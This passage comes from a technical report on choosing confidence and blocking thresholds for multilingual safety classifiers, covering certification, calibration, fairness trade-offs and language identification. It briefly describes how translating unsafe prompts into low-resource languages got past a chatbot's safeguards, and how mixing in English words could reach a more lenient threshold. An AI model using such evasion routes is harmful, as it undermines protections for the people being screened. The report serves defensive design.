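2. Start with the highest. Count the answers it accepts, *n*, and how many of those are correct, *c*.
3. Calculate the chance that a gate with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get at least *c* of *n* right by luck.
4. If that chance is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one.
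5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send every case to a person.

The chance in step 3 is

p = P(at least c correct out of n, if accuracy is 95%)

which comes from the binomial distribution, the same one that describes coin tosses. Suppose the three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Correct | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
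| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 3.7% | Passes |
| 0.98 | 200 | 196 | 2.6% | Passes |
| 0.97 | 300 | 288 | 26% | Fails |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.98. At 0.97, 96% of the accepted answers in the sample were correct, which met the target, but a gate that is only 95% accurate would do that well in about a quarter of samples.

Testing many thresholds doesn't multiply the risk of error. The operator ends up with a bad threshold only if they reach one that is really below 95% and it passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The procedure skips the highest thresholds if they accept too few answers to pass even without a single error. The minimum is 59 answers for a 95% target and 299 for a 99% target.

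The same steps work for a blocking gate if the operator counts false alarms among harmless texts instead of counting correct answers. The operator has to test the miss rate separately.

Brom and Weigang compared the two approaches in 190 evaluations across several models, languages and subjects. As in their test across locales, they fitted a threshold on each of thousands of random samples and counted the promise as broken if it clearly failed for more than 5% of them. Thresholds chosen only to meet the target on the sample broke the promise in 147 evaluations, while Learn then Test broke it in none.

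The price is lower coverage, especially for weak models:

| Model | Handled per 1,000, simple fitting | Handled per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Laya, after further training | 737 | 652 |
| Jev | 659 | 478 |
| Laya, as released | 277 | 89 |

Learn then Test may also fail to approve any threshold. Yao and colleagues tried to certify a 5% error rate in each language with 90% confidence, which takes at least 45 accepted answers even if none of them is wrong. The table shows how often they succeeded.

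| Labels per language | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Only accepted answers count towards the 45. If 30% of requests in a language score above the highest threshold, the operator needs about 150 labels to reach 45. If 10% do, the operator needs about 450. Operators therefore need the most labels for languages in which the model seldom gives high scores, and these languages often have the fewest labelled texts.

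Even with 500 labels, coverage still differed between languages. With Perplexity's model, the certified gates handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages, counting each failed certification as 0% coverage.

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers, may need fewer labels. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Vangala and Navya in which a shared threshold produced sets that contained the correct answer 90% of the time on average, which was the target, but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Separate thresholds, set with 100 to 200 labels per language, restored the 90% rate. But in languages where the model is unsure, the set often contains several answers, and a person then has to choose. When Yao and colleagues tried this method, the share of requests that got a single answer was higher in English than in the lowest language, and separate thresholds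 widened that gap from 30 to 51 percentage points.

### A moved threshold or a better classifier?

Some classifiers return only a label, so the operator has no score to recalibrate. If the classifier is a language model, the operator can rewrite its instructions instead. The new instructions may just make the model stricter or more lenient, which amounts to moving a threshold, or they may make it better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones.

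Marchenko and Somov tested this by having Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, label comments in six languages as toxic or not. Several programs rewrote the model's instructions and kept the version that scored best on a set of labelled comments. The table shows the effect of one new version in German and in Amharic, the language in which the model did worst with the original instructions.

| Language and instructions | Miss rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
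|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic, original | 40% | 16% | 72% |
| Amharic, rewritten | 15% | 29% | 78% |
| German, original | 21% | 24% | 78% |
| German, rewritten | 31% | 20% | 75% |

With the rewritten instructions, the model missed fewer toxic Amharic comments but produced more false positives, as it would have if it had only become stricter. To test this explanation, Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven versions of the instructions that changed only how strict the model should be, such as telling it to call a comment toxic only if the probability was at least 70%. The rewritten instructions gave a balanced accuracy 5.1 points higher than the best of these versions. The model caught more toxic Amharic comments at almost the same false positive rate, so it had become better at distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

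The same instructions did not improve results in Amharic with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. The drop in German could be due to chance, but it shows why an operator should check every language after changing instructions used for all of them.

If the classifier does return scores, an operator can run the same kind of test more directly by holding the false positive rate fixed and comparing miss rates before and after a change. If the miss rate stays the same, the change only moved the threshold.

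### Calibration texts must resemble live traffic

The guarantees above hold only if the calibration texts and the live texts come from the same source, and even small differences can break them. When Brom and Weigang tested their thresholds on new requests from the same public dataset, the Learn then Test guarantee failed in two of six cases. In one of them, the model's overall accuracy had fallen only from 97.5% to 96.5%, but a guarantee of 99% accuracy failed for 30% of the calibration samples.

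Thresholds for Laya were also calibrated separately in each of 51 languages, using 1,000 requests per language, and tested on 1,000 others. With simple fitting, the released model met a 95% accuracy target in three languages. With Learn then Test, it met the target in 35, but handled only 45 of every 1,000 requests in a typical language. Chance differences between the calibration and test requests may explain some of the failures in the other 16 languages.

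Ordinary typing mistakes can have a similar effect. The researchers added typos to 10% of the words in clean test requests, swapped some neighbouring words, and removed capitals, punctuation and accents. Jev's accuracy in English fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. Thresholds fitted on clean requests then missed 95% accuracy for 75% of the calibration samples. In Portuguese, where accuracy fell by a similar amount, they missed it for 15%. Carefully edited texts or translations are therefore a poor basis for a threshold if users type quickly, leave out accents or switch scripts.

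More labels don't solve this problem if the labelled prompts are unlike those from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a detector's thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 curated harmless prompts. The detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, and the size of the sample didn't explain the difference.

Traffic also changes over time. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which users began asking about new subjects partway through, or some labels changed meaning. If the operator changed nothing, the accuracy of accepted answers was below 95% in about 95% of the later batches of 500 requests. Refitting the threshold with Learn then Test after every batch reduced that share of batches to 37% when the subjects changed and 21% when the labels did. This required labels for 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests,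 respectively, though the gate had sent most of those requests to a person anyway. A switch from Portuguese to English caused almost no failures, because this model was about as accurate in English.

Labels from referred cases are a biased sample, since the gate refers the cases that are hardest for it to classify. The researchers therefore also labelled a random 5% of the accepted answers. A blocking gate needs a similar random check of the messages it lets through, because moderators normally see only the ones it flags.

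## Should all languages share one threshold, or should each have its own?

The same standard of evidence should apply to every language, which usually means setting different thresholds on the classifier's raw scores. If an operator first recalibrates the scores in each language, a single threshold on the new scores has the same effect. Either approach still leaves some languages less protected than others and requires identifying the language of each message.

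### The cost rule

Let *r* be the probability that a message is harmful, *F* the cost of blocking a harmless message, and *M* the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − r)F, and allowing it has an expected cost of rM. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

r > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. Among messages with a 0.2 probability of being harmful, the classifier blocks four harmless messages for each harmful one it stops. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

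*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions, and uses it to defend a single threshold for decisions such as bail and lending. Much of the argument also applies to languages. If scores are calibrated and errors do the same harm in every language, a single threshold gives the same treatment to a Tamil message and an English message that are equally likely to be harmful.

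The rule also minimises the total harm from errors within each language. A different threshold for Tamil would leave Tamil speakers worse off overall if they bear most of the harm from both kinds of error. That is roughly true of threats and insults, which mostly reach people who read the language. It isn't true of a request for help with building a bomb, because the victims could speak any language.

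Shared thresholds are also easier to manage. A company that screens for six kinds of harm in 50 languages has six thresholds to set and audit if the languages share them, and 300 if each language has its own. With shared thresholds, the system doesn't need to detect the language, and users can't switch to a language with a more lenient threshold.

That last advantage is smaller than it seems, because users can already gain by switching to a language in which harmful texts score low. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which unsafe prompts got past a chatbot's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time when translated into languages with little training data. Those safeguards were part of the chatbot, not a separate classifier with a threshold, and chatbots have changed a lot since then. But translation can also get harmful text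 past any classifier that understands some languages poorly.

### When the same score means different things

The cost rule applies to probabilities, so it fails if the scores aren't calibrated. Suppose a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of harm in English but only a 5% chance in another language. An operator who blocks at 0.2 in both intends to treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, but unknowingly treats it as 19 times as bad in the second language. To apply the same standard to both, the operator needs a higher threshold in the second language.

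Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the same score can mean different risks for different groups. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 on a tool that predicts reoffending were arrested again about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that applied a single threshold to these scores would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. They recommend taking gender into account when calculating the risk, then applying one threshold to everyone. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to take language into account when calculating the probability of harm, then apply one threshold to all languages.

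*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness (2019)* proves that an inaccurate classifier's decisions must differ to some degree from those that one threshold on the true probabilities would produce. Improving the classifier's accuracy for a group reduces the difference for that group. Sharing a threshold therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment if the classifier is much less accurate in some languages.

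Languages can need very different thresholds. In an exploratory test of OpenAI's service on voice assistant requests, Yao and colleagues looked for the threshold that kept errors among accepted answers at or below 5%. It was 0.52 in English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across all the languages tested. Each language had only 150 requests, so chance explains part of that range.

The Somali result in the last section comes from *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026), which compared shared and separate thresholds on news articles in 16 languages used in Africa. A simple classifier sorted the articles by topic and sent uncertain cases to a person. The target was for at most 10% of all articles to get a wrong automatic label. The table shows the results for Somali.

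| | Shared threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Articles sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic labels that were correct | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| All articles with a wrong automatic label | about 19% | about 3% |

The separate threshold met the target in Somali but quadrupled the amount of human review. It was stricter than necessary, since the target allowed up to 10% of articles to be mislabeled and only 3% were. A more lenient Somali threshold could probably have met the target with less review.

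Separate thresholds can raise or lower the total amount of review. Across all languages, they raised the share of articles sent to a person from 6.6% to 10.1%. In a second test, on the sentiment of tweets, the share fell from 59.4% to 58.4% because separate thresholds moved the reviewers' work to the languages that needed it.

### Why no threshold can equalise everything

Two mathematical results from the argument over COMPAS, the tool used in Broward County, show that fixing the scores can't settle the dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both claims could be true, as they were.

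Write *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate. For any classifier and any threshold,

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − m)

If precision and the miss rate are the same in two groups but prevalence differs, the false positive rates must differ too. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 messages in each of two languages, with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both:

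| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful messages caught | 800 | 160 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 200 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 0.4% |

People who write harmless messages in language A are over five times as likely to have one blocked. If the operator equalises the two error rates instead, precision differs. In the example at the start of the report, it was 82% in one language and 45% in the other.

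Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

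The average of calibrated scores equals the prevalence of harmful messages. In language A, where 10% of messages are harmful, the average score must be 0.10. If harmful messages average 0.60, they contribute 0.06 of that. Harmless messages must contribute the other 0.04, so their average score is about 0.044. In language B, where 2% of messages are harmful, the average score must be 0.02. If harmful messages again average 0.60, they contribute 0.012, which leaves harmless messages with an average of about 0.008. Harmless messages therefore score over five times as high in language A, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated in both languages.

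These results rule out a threshold that is fair in every sense, unless harm is equally common in each language or the classifier makes no mistakes. They don't determine which kind of equality matters most. An equal false positive rate protects people who write harmless messages, while an equal miss rate protects the targets of abuse. Equal precision means a flag is equally reliable in each language, which matters to moderators and anyone deciding an appeal.

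### The argument over equal error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue for equal error rates. They point out that a classifier often makes more mistakes about one group because its developer has less information about that group. Under a single threshold, members of the group bear the burden of those mistakes. If the law or a company's policy required equal error rates, the burden would shift to the developer, who would then have a reason to collect better data.

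An operator can equalise either false positives or misses across languages by setting one threshold per language. If the classifier ranks messages less accurately in one language than in English, no threshold in that language can match both English error rates, so equalising both would require making the English system worse. The method that Hardt and colleagues propose does this by using two thresholds and deciding at random whether to flag messages that score between them.

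Few operators would deliberately flag harmless English messages at random. Hardt and colleagues note that when error rates must match across groups, the group with the worst classifier limits how well the system can perform for anyone. They see this as an incentive to improve the classifier for that group. Until the developer improves it, though, matching error rates reduces protection for English speakers without increasing it for anyone else.

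Corbett-Davies and Goel object even to equalising only the false positive rates. In their example, the best policy is to detain defendants with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates is to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its explanation and data require this order.) A court would then detain some white defendants who posed little risk and release some black defendants who posed more, and the victims of those released would mostly come from the same communities as the people who harmed them.

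Giving two languages the same error rates can make errors worse overall. Suppose 10% of messages in language A and 2% in language B are harmful, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.98 and calibrated scores in both languages uses a threshold of 0.2. To give B the same error rates as A, the operator would have to lower B's threshold to about 0.044. For every 10,000 messages in B, this would prevent about 30 misses and add about 300 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 4, the weighted total of errors in B would rise from about 320 to just over 500.

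A low false positive rate can also be a sign of a bad classifier. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made risk scores less accurate for black defendants, fewer of these defendants crossed the threshold, whether or not they went on to reoffend. The two groups' false positive rates became equal when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57. Similarly, the guard models that wrongly flagged the fewest harmless sentences in romanised Hindi also missed the most hate.

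This objection is strong against equalising false positive rates alone but weaker against equalising both error rates, because a classifier that ranks one language's examples almost at random would fail the second requirement. Error rates are more useful for finding languages where the classifier works badly than as targets for setting thresholds.

### Recalibrating each language and sharing a threshold

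An operator can combine the two approaches by recalibrating the scores in each language and then using one threshold for all languages. If recalibration preserves the order of scores within each language, this blocks the same messages as setting a suitable threshold for each language on the raw scores.

The operator chooses how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss, applies that number to every language, and uses labelled texts to set each threshold. Thresholds can then differ between languages only because the same score means different things in them, unless the operator openly changes the number.

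Languages should sometimes have different thresholds, because the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss can vary between them. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that one threshold may be wrong when errors do more harm to some groups or when resources are limited. For example, a false alarm does less harm in a language with enough moderators to reverse it within an hour than in one that no moderator reads. A miss can do more harm during a war or an election.

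Even with perfect recalibration, the results remain unequal. The table continues the worked example, with scores that follow bell curves and a shared threshold of 0.2.

| Language | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of messages harmful, AUC 0.98 | 12% | 4% | 70% |
| 2% of messages harmful, AUC 0.98 | 28% | 1% | 59% |
| 10% of messages harmful, AUC 0.85 | 43% | 10% | 39% |

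Harm is rarer in the second language, so a message needs stronger evidence to reach a 20% chance of being harmful. The classifier therefore misses more harmful messages but blocks fewer harmless ones. At the rates of hate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 43% in French and 66% in Portuguese.

This is unfair to Portuguese speakers if fairness means equal miss rates, because a hateful Portuguese tweet is more likely to stay up than a hateful French one. But Portuguese speakers would still see less hate, with about 73 hateful tweets left up per 100,000, compared with about 260 in French. Lowering the Portuguese threshold to equalise the miss rates would block many harmless tweets for each additional hateful one it caught.

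Speakers of the third language have a stronger complaint. Harm is as common in their language as in the first, but they get more of both kinds of error because the classifier ranks their messages less accurately. In the extreme case described earlier, a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every message a score of 0.02. A shared threshold of 0.2 then blocks nothing, so these speakers get no protection.

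Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar problem in lending. A bank that estimates each applicant's risk from their postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history, could produce calibrated scores for black and white applicants and still deny loans to black applicants with good credit who live in poorer areas. They conclude that a fair system has to use the available information about each person. For a safety classifier, that means an operator can't excuse poor protection in Hindi by pointing to calibrated scores if a better Hindi classifier is available or affordable.

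Training on every language can make a shared threshold work more evenly, though not necessarily more accurately. Yao and colleagues tested a small classifier trained on voice assistant requests in all the languages they studied. Among requests it answered correctly in both English and another language, coverage at a shared threshold of 0.9 differed by an average of 1.8 points, far less than for the three commercial services. But its accepted answers were wrong more often, with an error rate of up to 13.9%, compared with at most 8.2% for the services.

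### Language identification

Separate thresholds and separate recalibration both depend on identifying the language of each message. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 in English and 0.5 in Tamil. If a threat in romanised Tamil scores 0.6 and the system misidentifies it as English, the system lets it through. A user who knows this could add English words to a Tamil message to get the higher threshold.

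Language identifiers are least reliable on the kinds of messages that safety classifiers often judge. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) found that recent identifiers do well on clean text but struggle with noisy, informal and mixed-language text. Identifiers also confuse closely related languages. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) worked on three such groups in *OpenLID-v3*: Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian; the Scandinavian languages; and Romance varieties of northern Italy and southern France.

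Mistaking one language for another matters only if their thresholds differ. An operator can use one threshold for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian if a given score means about the same in all three. Fedorova and colleagues improved their language identifier partly by merging varieties it couldn't reliably separate and by adding a label for text that isn't valid language. They also found that combining several identifiers increased precision but left many more texts in low-resource languages without a label, so the operator needs a rule for those texts too.

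If the scores are recalibrated, the system doesn't have to pick one language. It can average over the possibilities:

P(harmful) = Σ P(language) × P(harmful, given the score and language)

Suppose the language identifier gives a message a 70% chance of being Tamil and a 30% chance of being English. The message's raw score corresponds to a 30% chance of harm in Tamil and a 5% chance in English. The estimated chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225, so a system with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the message. This method works when the message is in one of the two languages but it is unclear which. It is less reliable when the message mixes both, because a mixed message may score differently from a message in either language. With enough labeled messages, an operator could recalibrate common mixtures, such as Tamil and English, as if they were separate languages.

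### Dialects

The same score can also mean different things for different speakers of one language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A threshold fitted on English can therefore still treat some English speakers unfairly.

A separate threshold for each dialect would require the system to guess how a person speaks, which sometimes comes close to guessing their race. The guess could be wrong, and many people would object to a company making it at all. Better labels may be a safer remedy. In the same study, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem came from the classifiers' training labels.

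Dialects also make it harder to decide how finely to group users. A single threshold for Arabic may work badly for Palestinians, but separate thresholds for every dialect, script and topic would leave too few labelled texts to set each one reliably. A practical rule is to split a group only when tests on new texts show that its members need clearly different thresholds and the system can tell them apart.

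### Political pressure

Separate thresholds give governments and companies an easy way to treat one language more harshly. A government that wanted to suppress criticism in a minority language could press a platform to lower the threshold for that language alone, and speakers of other languages wouldn't notice. A change to a shared threshold would affect speakers of every language and probably cause more protest.

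Sharing a threshold across languages doesn't remove this risk, because a platform can also change thresholds by location, as Meta did in 2023. With a shared threshold, an operator also can't respond to a real increase in threats in one language without blocking more messages in all the others. An operator who keeps separate thresholds can make abuse easier to detect by publishing the cost ratio, recording every change with a reason, and setting an end date for emergency changes.

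Agarwal and colleagues propose a test that outsiders can use to check a platform's results, which compares successful appeals with an error limit announced in advance. The test covers one combination of policy, language, market and model version at a time, and they warn that results for one combination don't carry over to another. A platform with separate thresholds would therefore need to announce an error limit for each language, or one limit that applies separately to each.

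### Fallbacks for languages with few labels

An operator also needs a rule for languages with too few labels to support a separate threshold. If the classifier doesn't work in the language, human review is the safest choice. Vangala and Vangala tested their tweet classifier on Oromo and Tigrinya, for which it had no training data. With the shared threshold, it labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets automatically, but only about a third of those labels were correct, roughly what random guessing among the three options would achieve. With separate thresholds, it sent 97% of Oromo tweets and 95% of Tigrinya tweets to a person. The classifier then saves almost no work, and Vangala and Vangala recommend treating such a high review rate as a reason to collect training data.

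Sabadin and colleagues likewise advise platforms to send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to moderators who speak them. This doesn't help with harmful messages that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence, so the operator still needs user reports and the random checks described in the last section.

If there aren't enough moderators, a fairly safe default for a confidence gate is the strictest threshold from the languages that have been tested. This sends more cases to a person but usually accepts fewer wrong answers. A blocking gate has no such default, because raising its threshold lets more harm through and lowering it silences more people who did nothing wrong.

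Pooling data from related languages to set a threshold is cheaper than human review, but related languages may not produce similar scores. In the watermark study by Nemecek and colleagues, detection varied mostly between language families rather than within them, which suggests that related languages can share a threshold. But only two of the eight families tested included more than one language. In the question-answering experiment described earlier, calibration learned on French failed badly in Spanish.

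Grouping languages by test results may work better. When Du and colleagues applied their English threshold to other languages, between 93.1% and 93.8% of accepted answers were correct in Malay, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese. These languages come from several families, but one slightly stricter threshold might bring all of them close to the 95% target. Hindi, at 91.3%, and Tamil, at 90.0%, would need a bigger correction. These figures are averages over 25 models, so an operator would still need a small labelled sample in each language to check that the grouping holds for their own classifier.
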